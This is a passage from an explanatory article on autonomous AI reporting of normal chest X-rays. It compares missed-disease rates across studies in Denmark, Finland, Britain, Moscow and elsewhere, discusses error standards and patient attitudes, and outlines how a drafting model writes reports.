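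Bazhin and colleagues tested the idea by giving each of the 411 missed X-rays in Moscow to a different product. The second product caught 130, or 32%. It caught 74 of the 290 clinically significant misses, far from the complete elimination that Vasilev's review, by many of the same researchers, had predicted. It did worst on nodules, catching only 14% of the missed ones. (When calculating the overall improvement, the paper uses 112 fewer misses instead of 130, without explaining the difference.)

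The choice of products, which the paper identifies by number, made a big difference. Product 3 caught 36% of the 358 abnormal X-rays that products 1 and 2 had missed. But product 2 missed all 53 of the abnormal X-rays that product 3 had missed. On this evidence, a hospital that already used product 3 would gain no safety by adding product 2.

Lunit found a similar overlap between two of its own models: the model trained to treat any finding, device or badly positioned image as abnormal, and INSIGHT CXR3, which detects specific abnormalities. AuntMinnie reports that INSIGHT CXR3 caught only four of the 24 significant or critical cases that the other model had missed. The product in Lunit's *Chest X-ray AI* (2025) also combines two such models. It flags an X-ray as normal only if one model finds none of 12 target abnormalities and the other classifies the image as normal with high confidence.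 Lunit sells it as an aid to doctors, not for autonomous reporting.

A second system also lowers the yield, because each system sends a radiologist some normal X-rays that the other would have cleared. Bazhin and colleagues estimate that sorting could become 15% to 20% less efficient. A hospital willing to accept that loss could instead lower the threshold of the system it already has. A second system is worth buying only if, at the same yield, it catches more disease than lowering the threshold would, and the Moscow experiment didn't compare the two options.

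## How often do autonomous systems miss disease?

ChestLink missed less than 1% of abnormal chest X-rays in each of three studies, in Denmark, Finland and Britain. The share of its normal reports that were wrong varied much more, from 0.5% to 7.7%. In two large screening studies of other products, that share was about 0.1%. Most of the findings ChestLink missed were minor, but they included at least one pneumonia, and other products missed masses that could be cancer. Radiologists also read the X-rays in all of these studies, so the results are estimates of what the systems would miss if radiologists stopped reading them.

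### The Danish results in full

Plesner and colleagues used consecutive frontal X-rays of 1,529 adults from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics. The median age was 69. Chest radiologists judged each X-ray without knowing the software's answer, and ChestLink sorted the same X-rays like this:

| | ChestLink reports as normal | ChestLink sends to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
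| Abnormal X-rays | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Normal X-rays | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

ChestLink missed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (0.9%), but those ten errors made up 7.7% of the 130 X-rays it reported as normal, or one in 13. It correctly cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, which were only 7.8% of all the X-rays. Including the ten errors, it would have spared radiologists from reading 8.5% of all the X-rays.

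With only 130 normal reports, the false omission rate in such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Only one of the ten misses was a critical finding, the faint pneumonia that the hospital's own report had also missed. Plesner told RSNA that the team couldn't find a single X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. That is encouraging, but the true rate of critical misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

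### Who settles a disagreement?

The Finnish and British studies of ChestLink started from existing reports instead of having a panel read every X-ray again. When ChestLink cleared an X-ray that had been reported as abnormal, someone had to decide whether the finding mattered.

Keski-Filppula and colleagues analysed 9,579 X-rays of primary care patients in the city of Oulu from 2019 and 2020. ChestLink cleared 1,701 of them. For 156 of these, the original report described an abnormality, which would make the false omission rate 9.2%, higher than in Denmark. Two radiologists who co-wrote the paper then reviewed the 156 X-rays and judged that 147 showed nothing significant. That left nine misses and a false omission rate of 0.5%.

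Four of the nine patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had a slight cloudiness in the lungs that might have been mild pneumonia, and one had a little fluid around a lung. The researchers consider the risk negligible, but they had no CT scans or follow-up, so they couldn't confirm the X-ray findings or find out what happened to the patients.

Many of the 147 decisions look reasonable, since the dismissed findings included healed rib fractures and small bands of collapsed lung that usually clear up on their own. But Schalekamp and colleagues point out that the method favours the software. The two radiologists re-examined only the X-rays that had been counted as ChestLink misses, so their review could lower the number of misses but hardly raise it. For the other 1,499 cleared X-rays, they checked only the wording of the old reports, which couldn't reveal a tumour that both ChestLink and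 the original radiologist had missed.

The British study is much larger. Sonam Vadera, a medical student in Birmingham, presented it in December 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives the results. Language software classed 37,048 of 82,761 inpatient and outpatient reports as normal. ChestLink reported 9,821 X-rays as normal, which is 26.5% of the normal ones and about 12% of the total. It cleared 426 X-rays that the clinician had called abnormal, and the researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

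Of the 9,821 normal reports, 4.3% (about one in 23) contradicted the clinician, and 0.15% (about one in 650) did so in a way that mattered. These published rates are shares of the normal reports, not of all 82,761 X-rays. (The 426 disagreements may be additional to the 9,821, but the rates would barely change.) If all the remaining reports described an abnormality, ChestLink missed 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays, the same share as in Denmark.

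In both studies, reviewers judged about 95% of the disagreements too unimportant to count, so the low error rates depend heavily on that judgement. If the British researchers were wrong about one in ten of the disagreements they dismissed, the number of significant misses would rise from 15 to 56. AuntMinnie gives no details of the 15, so they could be anything from a small amount of fluid to a cancer.

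### Products that clear more X-rays

Software that clears a larger share of normal X-rays could save hospitals more work, but the results so far include more errors. The Dutch study covered two weeks of X-rays from October 2016, with one X-ray per patient. The patients' median age was 61. At the cautious threshold, Lunit's software had more than twice the yield that ChestLink had in Denmark, but 4.8% of its normal reports missed a finding that was at least clinically relevant. Lunit's software performed about equally well at the two hospitals.

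Sridharan and colleagues (2024) tested Lunit's software at a general hospital in Singapore in a prospective study, meaning they planned it in advance and collected results as patients came in. According to the evidence review by Vasilev and colleagues, the software cleared 5,989 of 20,944 X-rays (29%), and 299 of those were abnormal, a false omission rate of 5%. Vasilev and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 69%. But Nash and colleagues cite the same study for a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of 67%, which would lower the false omission rate to about 2%. The two accounts may count different findings as abnormal. The software sorted X-rays into normal, non-urgent and urgent, and the review treated both non-urgent and urgent as abnormal.

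Older British results show how widely products can differ. In 2019, Annarumma and colleagues tested a system for prioritising X-rays, and 147 of the 545 it called normal were abnormal, a false omission rate of 27%. Blake and colleagues (2023) tested software in East Kent that cleared 390 of 993 X-rays, a yield of 39%. Three of those 390 were abnormal, a false omission rate of 0.8%. That would be remarkably low for a sample in which half of the X-rays were abnormal, but three misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

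### Results from mass screening

The largest studies come from programmes that X-ray mostly healthy people. AlJasmi and colleagues (2024) studied software from the Indian company Qure.ai at centres in the United Arab Emirates that screen migrants for visas. By the review's counts, 19,632 of 1,309,443 X-rays (1.5%) were abnormal. The software missed 749 of the abnormal X-rays (3.8%), about four times the share that ChestLink missed in Denmark. But it cleared 936,252 X-rays (71.5% of the total), and only 0.08% of those were abnormal.

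In Moscow, clinics had ordered the X-rays for adults' preventive check-ups. They included fluorography, a form of chest X-ray used for mass screening. The researchers tuned all three products to miss nothing, without regard to specificity. The products were meant to flag any departure from normal, including the effects of old operations and of age. Radiologists reported every X-ray in the usual way, and the software's results did not affect patients' care.

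The products cleared 54.8% of the X-rays as normal between May and September 2024. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) puts clinically significant errors at 0.05% of cases. That figure is the 290 significant misses divided by all 575,549 X-rays, including the 260,058 that the software would have passed to a radiologist. As a share of the normal reports, significant errors are 0.09%, and all 411 errors are 0.13%, or about one in 770. These rates are minimums because they include only abnormalities that somebody noticed.

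| Study | Share of X-rays that were abnormal | Yield | Normal reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospitals (Plesner and colleagues) | 72% | 8.5% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| Finland, primary care (Keski-Filppula and colleagues) | 52% | 18% | 9 of 1,701 (0.5%); 156 (9.2%) before review |
| Britain, inpatients and outpatients (AuntMinnie) | About 55% | 12% | 426 of 9,821 (4.3%); 15 (0.15%) significant |
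| Netherlands, hospitals, cautious threshold (Schalekamp and colleagues) | 71% | 19% | 60 of 314 (19.1%); 15 (4.8%) at least clinically relevant |
| Singapore, hospital (Sridharan and colleagues) | 61% | 29% | 299 of 5,989 (5.0%) |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening (AlJasmi and colleagues) | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 (0.08%) |
| Moscow, preventive check-ups (Bazhin and colleagues) | Unclear | 54.8% | 411 of 315,491 (0.13%); 290 (0.09%) significant |

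None of these studies measured errors in live autonomous reporting, where no radiologist reads the X-rays that the software clears. Researchers could count the misses only because a radiologist had also read those X-rays. The Danish team recommended prospective studies in which radiologists continue to check the cleared X-rays, and the Singapore and Moscow studies come closest to this design. Oxipit's claim about its pilots, which Hardian Health questioned, cannot replace such studies.

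### Why hospitals and screening programmes get such different results

Much of the difference in yield comes from the share of patients whose X-rays are normal. ChestLink cleared a similar share of the normal X-rays in its three studies: 28% in Denmark, 36% in Finland and about 27% in Britain. But even perfect software could have cleared only 28% of all the Danish X-rays, compared with 98.5% of those in the Emirates.

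The share of wrong normal reports also depends on how common disease is. Suppose ChestLink were used at the visa centres, where 1.5% of X-rays are abnormal, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in Denmark. By the formula given earlier, 0.05% of its normal reports would be wrong, instead of 7.7%. A hospital with patients like the Danish ones therefore can't expect a screening programme's error rate, even with the same product.

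A low false omission rate in a healthy population is weak evidence that the software is good. Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a system on about a million X-rays in India, of which only 0.3% were abnormal by the review's counts. The system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, a very poor result for a screening test, yet only 0.1% of its normal reports were wrong. A program that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong 0.3% of the time.

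*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, gives a smaller example from an emergency department. Only four of the 346 X-rays showed air around the lung, and the software missed one of them. Because so few X-rays showed it, the software was still right 99.7% of the time when it found no air.

Screening programmes can also choose a threshold that clears more X-rays, because few of the extra ones will be abnormal. The software at the visa centres cleared 73% of the normal X-rays, far more than ChestLink did anywhere. This saves a lot of work, but the software missed 749 people with abnormal X-rays. Since screening is meant to find such people, those running a programme should look at the 3.8% of abnormal X-rays that the software missed before they look at the 0.08%.

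Part of the gap may come from how thoroughly the researchers looked for errors. The Danish radiologists checked every X-ray for any abnormality, however trivial. In Korea, Yoo and colleagues (2022) studied people having health checks, about 11% of whom had an abnormal X-ray. Of the 2,526 X-rays the software cleared, 18 (0.7%) were abnormal, which is several times the rate in Moscow. Different patients, different products or a less thorough search for misses in Moscow could explain the difference.

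### What the software missed

A 2025 paper by Bazhin and colleagues on the Moscow study has the most detailed breakdown of missed disease. The researchers considered 290 of the 411 errors significant. Of these, 188 involved cloudy areas in the lung, which can be signs of pneumonia or tuberculosis, and 78 involved nodules. The other 24 included nine cases of a widened centre of the chest, five of fluid around a lung, three of partly collapsed lung and two of a cavity in the lung. Of the 121 insignificant errors, 76 involved healed fractures and 44 involved calcium deposits.

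The last of the 121 was an enlarged heart. The Finnish radiologists counted slightly enlarged hearts as potentially significant, and these made up four of ChestLink's nine misses in Finland. Under the Moscow rule, only the other five would have counted as significant.

Two radiologists then reviewed the Moscow patients' records. Of the 188 patients with cloudy lungs, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory infection and abnormal sounds in the chest. One was a 28-year-old man with a fever and a productive cough. The software classified his X-ray as normal, although it showed a shadow about ten centimetres across. Bazhin and colleagues conclude that patients like him should have a diagnostic X-ray and be excluded from autonomous sorting.

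The Moscow software would have made far fewer significant errors in a programme that excluded people with symptoms, and a doctor who has heard crackles in a patient's chest has good reason to question a normal report. But missing a shadow that large still counts against the software, because it isn't a borderline finding and the researchers had tuned the software to miss nothing.

Older X-rays could also have helped. Nineteen of the patients with cloudy lungs were having a repeat X-ray during or after treatment, and the software had correctly marked the disease the first time in nine of these cases. Fourteen of the nodules were visible on earlier X-rays or CT scans. In all, the records contained useful information for 198 of the 290 significant misses.

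The remaining 92 patients had no warning signs in their records, and 62 of them had nodules. These missed nodules may be the most worrying errors in the study, because some nodules are early cancers and a patient without symptoms has no obvious reason to come back. Bazhin and colleagues don't report how many turned out to be cancer, so we can't tell how much harm the errors would have done.

Hospital studies have found serious misses too. Keski-Filppula and colleagues compare their results with those of Dyer and colleagues, who tested another autonomous system on British X-rays in 2021. That system missed critical findings on four of the 584 X-rays it classed as normal with high confidence: two lung masses, a nodule and a dense cloudy area. That rate, 0.7%, is close to the Danish rate of critical misses (one in 130, or 0.8%) and well above the British rate of significant misses for ChestLink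 (0.15%). The comparison is only rough because the three groups of researchers defined serious findings differently and looked for them in different ways.

### The 2026 evidence review

In a January 2026 review, Vasilev and colleagues screened 327 records and included 11 studies. They calculated a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). The pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its interval of 53% to 99.7% is so wide that the estimate is almost useless. They rated five of the studies as having a high risk of bias and the overall certainty of the evidence as low, but still concluded that the technology is ready for clinical practice.

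The data have bigger problems than that rating suggests. For example, one column mixes shares of all X-rays with shares of the normal ones. The review's "weighted average" of 42.3% for that column is actually the plain average of its 12 entries, so a dataset of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%, nearly all of it from three huge datasets. Neither average would help a hospital predict its own yield.

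Some of the review's figures don't match the original papers. The review lists 18 missed abnormal X-rays for the Dutch study, but Schalekamp and colleagues reported 60 at one threshold and 311 at the other. The review's sensitivity of 92% for that study appears to be the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised at its default threshold. The review also gives a specificity of 98.3% for the study by Dyer and colleagues. According to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, that system cleared only 24.9% of the normal X-rays, so its specificity was about 25%.

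The figures for Moscow are also hard to believe. The review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays that the software flagged, even though the researchers had ignored specificity when they tuned it. The researchers seem to have treated every flagged X-ray as truly abnormal. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, while the review's introduction gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. Moscow's broad definition of "not normal" could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

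This matters because Moscow's 99.9% sensitivity depends on how many X-rays were abnormal. With 290 misses, sensitivity would be 99.5% if 10% of the X-rays were really abnormal, but 95% if only 1% were. The review's estimate for the general population has a similar weakness. The three studies it treats as representative had sensitivities of 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7%, yet its combined estimate is 99.9%, the same as the Moscow result.

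Yuriy Vasilev is the first author of both the review and the Moscow study, which share several other authors. The review rates the Moscow study as having a low risk of bias and describes it as the only large study under real-world conditions. It rates the Danish study as having a high risk, partly because its patients didn't represent the general population. That is a fair concern for a screening programme, but a hospital considering the software for its own patients would learn more from the Danish study than from the pooled average.

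### Which patients are at greater risk?

Researchers know more about how much work the software saves in different patient groups than about how much disease it misses. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says that ChestLink correctly cleared 6.2% of the Danish X-rays from emergency departments and 11.6% of those from outpatients. The Danish researchers concluded that outpatient clinics were a particularly good place to use the software. The higher share of cleared X-rays supports this, but the study had only ten misses in total, too few to establish whether the software was also safer for outpatients.

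Nash and colleagues warn that some studies have found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities, and that the appearance of a normal chest X-ray may vary by ethnicity. Such a difference is easy to miss in a small study. If 55 of the 1,100 Danish patients with abnormal X-rays had belonged to a minority, ChestLink would have missed an average of about 0.5 of them at its overall miss rate. At four times that rate, it would have missed about two, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

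Larger studies help only if researchers record who the patients were. The Finnish team had no demographic data, so it couldn't compare results by sex or age. The British study, with 426 disagreements, should be large enough to compare results by age, sex and perhaps ethnicity. Hospitals considering ChestLink could ask for that breakdown and a description of the 15 significant misses.

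## How many errors are acceptable, given that radiologists also err?

Published estimates of how often radiologists miss disease on chest X-rays range from about 0.1% to 40%, mostly because researchers counted different things and some searched for misses more thoroughly than others. Software can look safe or dangerous depending on which estimate its makers or critics choose for comparison.

### How often radiologists miss disease

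The lowest figure comes from a check on everyday reports. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Oxipit's software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' signed reports and found possible discrepancies in 5,289. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these at about three seconds each and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them as clinically relevant misses, or 0.14% of all the X-rays. The misses were 25 nodules, six small pockets of air around the lung and four cloudy areas.

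This figure is a minimum because nobody reread the 19,815 X-rays on which the software and the report agreed, and the software looked for only seven kinds of missed finding. It is also a share of all the X-rays, so it isn't comparable with a false omission rate. But even if all 35 misses were among the 16,414 X-rays reported as normal, only 0.2% of those reports would have been wrong.

Rereading every image gives a much higher figure. In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues, 2022), two chest radiologists reread 2,407 X-rays that eight sites in India and the United States had reported as normal. They found something unreported on at least 14%, most often a nodule. They rated between two-thirds and three-quarters of the missed findings as clinically important, including borderline ones.

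Some of those findings may not have been real. The Dutch hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of their 47 suspected misses, seven because the finding wasn't clearly there and three because older images showed it hadn't changed. Kaviani and colleagues relied on agreement between their two radiologists. They counted 177 missed nodules in patients with an average age of 39, and many nodules at that age are harmless. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* (Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues, 2022) covers reports that American radiologists later corrected. In that study, 34 patients with missed nodules had CT scans, and two of them had cancer.

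The highest error rates come from studies that start with patients known to have a disease. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists several. In 1981, Forrest and colleagues reviewed earlier X-rays of people with lung cancer and found that radiologists had failed to report 40% of the visible tumours. In a 1999 study by Quekel and colleagues, radiologists missed 19% of lung cancers. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 millimetres, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. A tumour is easier to see once you know it is there, so these studies make the original readers look careless. They also divide the misses by the number of cancers. If a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, ten of which show cancer, and misses three of the cancers, the error rate is 30% of the cancers but 0.3% of all the X-rays.

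Brady cites an average error rate of 3% to 5% for everyday work across all kinds of imaging. Two observers reading emergency X-rays in 1999 seriously disagreed on 5% to 9% of them, and the researchers estimated from this that each observer was wrong on 3% to 6%.

### Software and radiologists on the same X-rays

A fair comparison needs the same X-rays and the same reference standard for both. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, the 2024 Danish study, comes close. Its 1,961 patients had a median age of 72. Two chest radiologists classed 1,231 X-rays as abnormal and 730 as unremarkable. For the three operating thresholds mentioned earlier, the published percentages also allow us to work out the yield and the false omission rate:

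| Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays missed | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Yield | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | About 24 | 385 (52.7%) | 21% | About 6% |

The hospitals' own reports had a sensitivity of only 87.2%, describing 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays as unremarkable. Even if they had correctly described all 730 unremarkable X-rays, 158 of their 888 normal reports (18%) would have been wrong by the panel's standard. The software did far better by this measure, but it cleared only the X-rays that were easiest for it to classify, while the radiologists had to report them all.

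The researchers also asked whether the software's mistakes were worse. They lowered its sensitivity to 87.2%, so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the reports did, and a radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked that someone had already acted, or asked for follow-up imaging. The software had 27 critical misses (2.2% of the abnormal X-rays) and the reports had 14 (1.1%), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The software also had slightly more clinically significant misses, 51 against 44, and fewer insignificant ones, 80 against 100, but chance could explain both differences.

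RSNA's account includes examples of critical misses. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan, but the software missed it when set to 98% sensitivity and caught it only at 99%. In a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist's report missed enlarged lymph nodes that the software caught at every threshold. In a 49-year-old woman, the radiologist's report missed a faint new rib fracture, as did the software, even at its most cautious setting.

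Part of the difference may arise because the software lacked clinical context and because radiologists tend to leave trivial findings out of their reports, omissions that the study counted as misses. To reach the same total of misses, the software had to be set loosely enough to miss visible disease, at a threshold that nobody proposes for autonomous reporting.

Still, the result shows that software can match radiologists' sensitivity and be less safe. To match their rate of critical misses, the software needed 95.4% sensitivity, at which it missed about 57 abnormal X-rays instead of 158. All three thresholds in the table are stricter than that. But the researchers set them using the same X-rays they used to measure the results, whereas a hospital has to choose its threshold in advance. The strictest threshold also depends on a single missed X-ray.

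### No worse than the average radiologist

The most obvious standard is that software should miss no more disease than an average radiologist. It appeals because patients already accept that level of risk, and because a stricter standard could block useful software.

Researchers usually test such a standard with a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* used a margin of five percentage points. Three AI systems passed, detecting 62.5% to 77.3% of suspected lung cancers, compared with 59.3% for the doctors who first read the X-rays. That margin would be too generous for autonomous reporting, because it would allow about 62 extra misses among the 1,231 abnormal Danish X-rays. The Danish software would also have passed at the setting where it made twice as many critical misses as the reports, because its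 overall sensitivity was the same.

A bigger problem with only requiring autonomous software to match a radiologist's error rate is that the software works ahead of the radiologist, so its misses add to the radiologist's. Suppose a radiologist misses 50 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays, and a hospital adds software that is exactly as good. The software wrongly clears 50. The radiologist reads the other 950 and, if the two make unrelated errors, misses another 48 or so. The total is now about 98, almost twice as many as before. If the software had a sensitivity of 99%, it would wrongly clear ten, and the total would be about 60.

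The real increase is probably smaller, because some X-rays are difficult for both software and radiologists. If the only abnormal X-rays the software cleared were ones the radiologist would have missed anyway, the total would stay at 50. It could fall if the software's warnings helped the radiologist read the rest. A better version of this standard would compare the whole hospital's misses with and without the software, and count critical ones separately.

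### No worse than a reporting radiographer

Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should at least meet the competency standards for Britain's reporting radiographers. They refer to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for the education, training and preceptorship of reporting practitioners* (2023), which the college published jointly with the radiographers' professional body.

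The attraction of holding software to the standard for non-radiologists is that Britain has already decided which of them may report X-rays. That standard needn't be low, since British research has found that trained radiographers read chest X-rays about as accurately as consultant radiologists.

But the document is about training people, and covers learning outcomes, teaching and assessment. A radiographer who passes can also read the request, look up an older X-ray and ask a colleague about a doubtful shadow. Software could match the radiographer's exam score without being able to do any of this. The profession doesn't fully agree on the standards either. AuntMinnieEurope's *Controversy breaks out over new U.K. standards for chest x-rays* reports a fierce dispute over the different requirements for radiographers and trainee radiologists, and quotes one expert who called the document "an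 unholy mess".

### No critical misses

A ban on critical misses would focus on the errors that harm patients most and let hospitals tolerate missed bony spurs and old scars. It makes sense as a target, but requiring it for approval would rule out every system and every radiologist. In the 2024 Danish study, the hospitals' reports contained 14 critical misses. The software missed only one abnormal X-ray at its strictest threshold, but that X-ray showed a new rib fracture, which counted as critical.

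The standard would also depend on individual judgements, such as whether the catheter in that study had really slipped into a side vein. A company that had to avoid every such case would keep lowering its threshold until the software cleared very few X-rays, and radiologists would save almost no time.

### Better than a late report or none

Where nobody reports an X-ray for weeks, or at all, software could help patients even if it made more mistakes than a radiologist. In the meantime, the doctor who requested the X-ray usually has to interpret it. In *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, emergency doctors read 7,261 chest X-rays, and radiologists disagreed with 616 of their readings (8.5%). Across X-rays of all parts of the body, about three-quarters of disagreements needed no action and only about 2% were major.

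This standard is reasonable only if the alternative is no report. The median wait in England is two days, so most patients there would be swapping a radiologist's report for a faster one from software. A hospital with a backlog could also use software to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, while keeping every X-ray in the radiologist's queue.

An incorrect normal report can also be worse than no report. A doctor who knows that an X-ray is unreported may look at it again or ask a colleague. After a report of "no abnormality", the same doctor may stop looking and tell the patient not to worry.

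### What a study needs to show

Suppose a company claims that fewer than one in 1,000 of its autonomous normal reports misses something significant. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* reports is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that happens when *n* × *p* is about 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule of thumb. To support its claim, the company needs about 3,000 normal reports with no significant misses, about 4,700 with one, or about 6,300 with two.

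All 3,000 X-rays must be ones the software cleared. At ChestLink's 8.5% yield in the 2023 Danish study, a hospital would have to process about 35,000 X-rays to get them. A screening programme where the software cleared 55% would need about 5,500. In the 2024 Danish study, the strictest threshold cleared 180 X-rays with one miss, so the actual false omission rate could be as high as 2.6%.

These calculations account only for chance. If the radiologists who check the cleared X-rays overlook 30% of the abnormalities the AI missed, the company needs about 4,300 reports without a known miss instead of 3,000. Researchers can reduce this problem by having two people read each cleared X-ray and by following patients up with CT scans or medical records. A result from one group of patients also doesn't prove safety in another, so to make the same claim about emergency patients, the company needs 3,000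 normal reports from that group.

To show that software is no worse than radiologists, a study also has to judge the hospital's routine reports by the same reference standard. The people grading the misses shouldn't know whether the software or a radiologist made them. The researchers should set the threshold and the acceptable margin before they start, and include patients as they arrive. Few studies have worked this way, and only two of the 11 in the review by Vasilev and colleagues were prospective.

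### Do machines deserve a stricter standard?

People who work with AI seem to accept fewer errors from it than from humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen radiology department that spent almost a year preparing to use software that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The software got the first patient wrong. The team was surprised by how sceptical it became, and polled the department's staff. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from a human reader but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, the software had been wrong in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%, so neither met the standard that the staff set for AI.

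The poll was small and informal, and a missed tumour is far more serious than a misgraded knee. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive colleagues because they know and like them, which is a poor reason to set a different safety standard. They conclude that the acceptable error rate needn't always be lower for AI than for humans, especially if AI helps departments that are short of staff.

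A better reason is that software can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist who tends to overlook nodules behind the heart puts only their own patients at risk. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, made this argument. Repeated mistakes also matter for a patient who has several X-rays. If two radiologists each read one X-ray, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing a nodule, the chance that both miss it is 4%. The same software may well miss it both times, particularly if the nodule hasn't grown.

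Consistency also has advantages. Software doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and a company that discovers its software misses a certain abnormality can correct the problem in every hospital at once. But the problem is harder to discover when no radiologist sees the X-rays the software clears.

Autonomous software should miss far fewer abnormal X-rays than a radiologist does, as Plesner also concludes. The software's misses add to the radiologist's, which would be reason enough for a stricter standard even if patients forgave machines as readily as they forgive doctors. Another reason sometimes given, that no second reader checks the software's reports, is weaker because most hospitals don't have one for radiologists either.

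### What patients and the public accept

Nash and colleagues write that 80% of people in a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. The paper they cite for this dates from 2023, before the survey took place. The figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which describes a poll of 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024. The polling company J.L. Partners asked which of these views was closest to their own:

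| View | Share |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan or test, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans and tests without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without input from a radiologist | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% matches the sum of the three answers that involve AI, so it includes the 5%. People could choose only one answer, so the 5% are those who liked autonomy best, and others might have tolerated it. The question also covered all scans and tests and the detection of illness, whereas autonomous chest X-ray reporting is limited to normal results. In the same poll, 47% believed AI was already capable of analysing scans instead of a radiologist, so many people who think AI could do the job still want a doctor involved.

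Morton, in *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader*, reports that most of 1,041 patients surveyed at a Dublin hospital would not agree to AI as the only reader of their images, even if it were quicker and more accurate. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, 23 of 518 participants (4.4%) were comfortable with AI alone, while 71% preferred it as a second reader. In the same survey, 19.5% wanted immediate results from AI, while 57.1% would wait between a few hours and a few days for a radiologist.

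*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) also describes strong opposition to autonomous decisions among 162 outpatients in London. This description is based on the 71% who said doctors should be responsible when AI is used for medical decisions. A patient could hold that view and still be happy for software to report a normal X-ray, as long as a doctor was responsible for the result. The patients were divided on accuracy, with 36% expecting AI to make fewer errors than doctors and 29% expecting it to make more.

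Better accuracy alone may not win people over, since most of the Dublin patients refused software assumed to be better than a radiologist. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues also found that 96% of respondents wanted to be told if AI had interpreted their images. None of these surveys covered normal chest X-rays specifically or gave people an error rate to consider. A hospital planning autonomous reporting could ask its own patients whether they would accept it for normal chest X-rays, and at what error rate, after telling them how often the software and its radiologists miss something and how long each report would take.

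## How does a model draft a full report?

A drafting model has to write a report that a radiologist could sign, describing everything relevant in the image, whereas autonomous systems such as ChestLink only have to decide whether a chest X-ray is normal. In some recent tests, radiologists accepted unedited drafts about as often as they accepted reports written by colleagues, but quality varies greatly between models.

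### From image to sentences

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in MAIRA-X, a vision-language model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Suppose MAIRA-X receives the X-ray of the 64-year-old smoker from earlier, who has a one-centimetre lump behind the left collarbone.

The program shrinks the image to 518 pixels across and divides it into a grid of 37 by 37 squares. On an X-ray about 40 centimetres wide, the lump would fill roughly one square. A neural network called an image encoder, which was trained on X-rays without their reports, turns each of the 1,369 squares into a list of numbers. These numbers, called features, capture patterns in the square and how the square relates to the rest of the image.

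A smaller network, the adapter, converts the features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model can then process the image as if it were 1,369 extra words of text. MAIRA-X also takes a side view and an earlier frontal X-ray if they exist, along with the reason for the request and the full previous report.

The language model writes the report one word at a time. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) At each step it calculates a probability for every word that could come next, given the inputs and the words it has already written:

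probability of a report = P(word 1 | inputs) × P(word 2 | inputs, word 1) × P(word 3 | inputs, words 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the draft so far reads "The lungs are", and the model gives "clear" a probability of 60% and "not" 30%. If the program always picks the most probable word, the draft will say the lungs are clear, and the radiologist won't see the 30%. A classifier that gave the same X-ray a suspicion score of 30 out of 100 could still send it to a radiologist, because a hospital can set the operating threshold far below 50.

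### Learning from old reports

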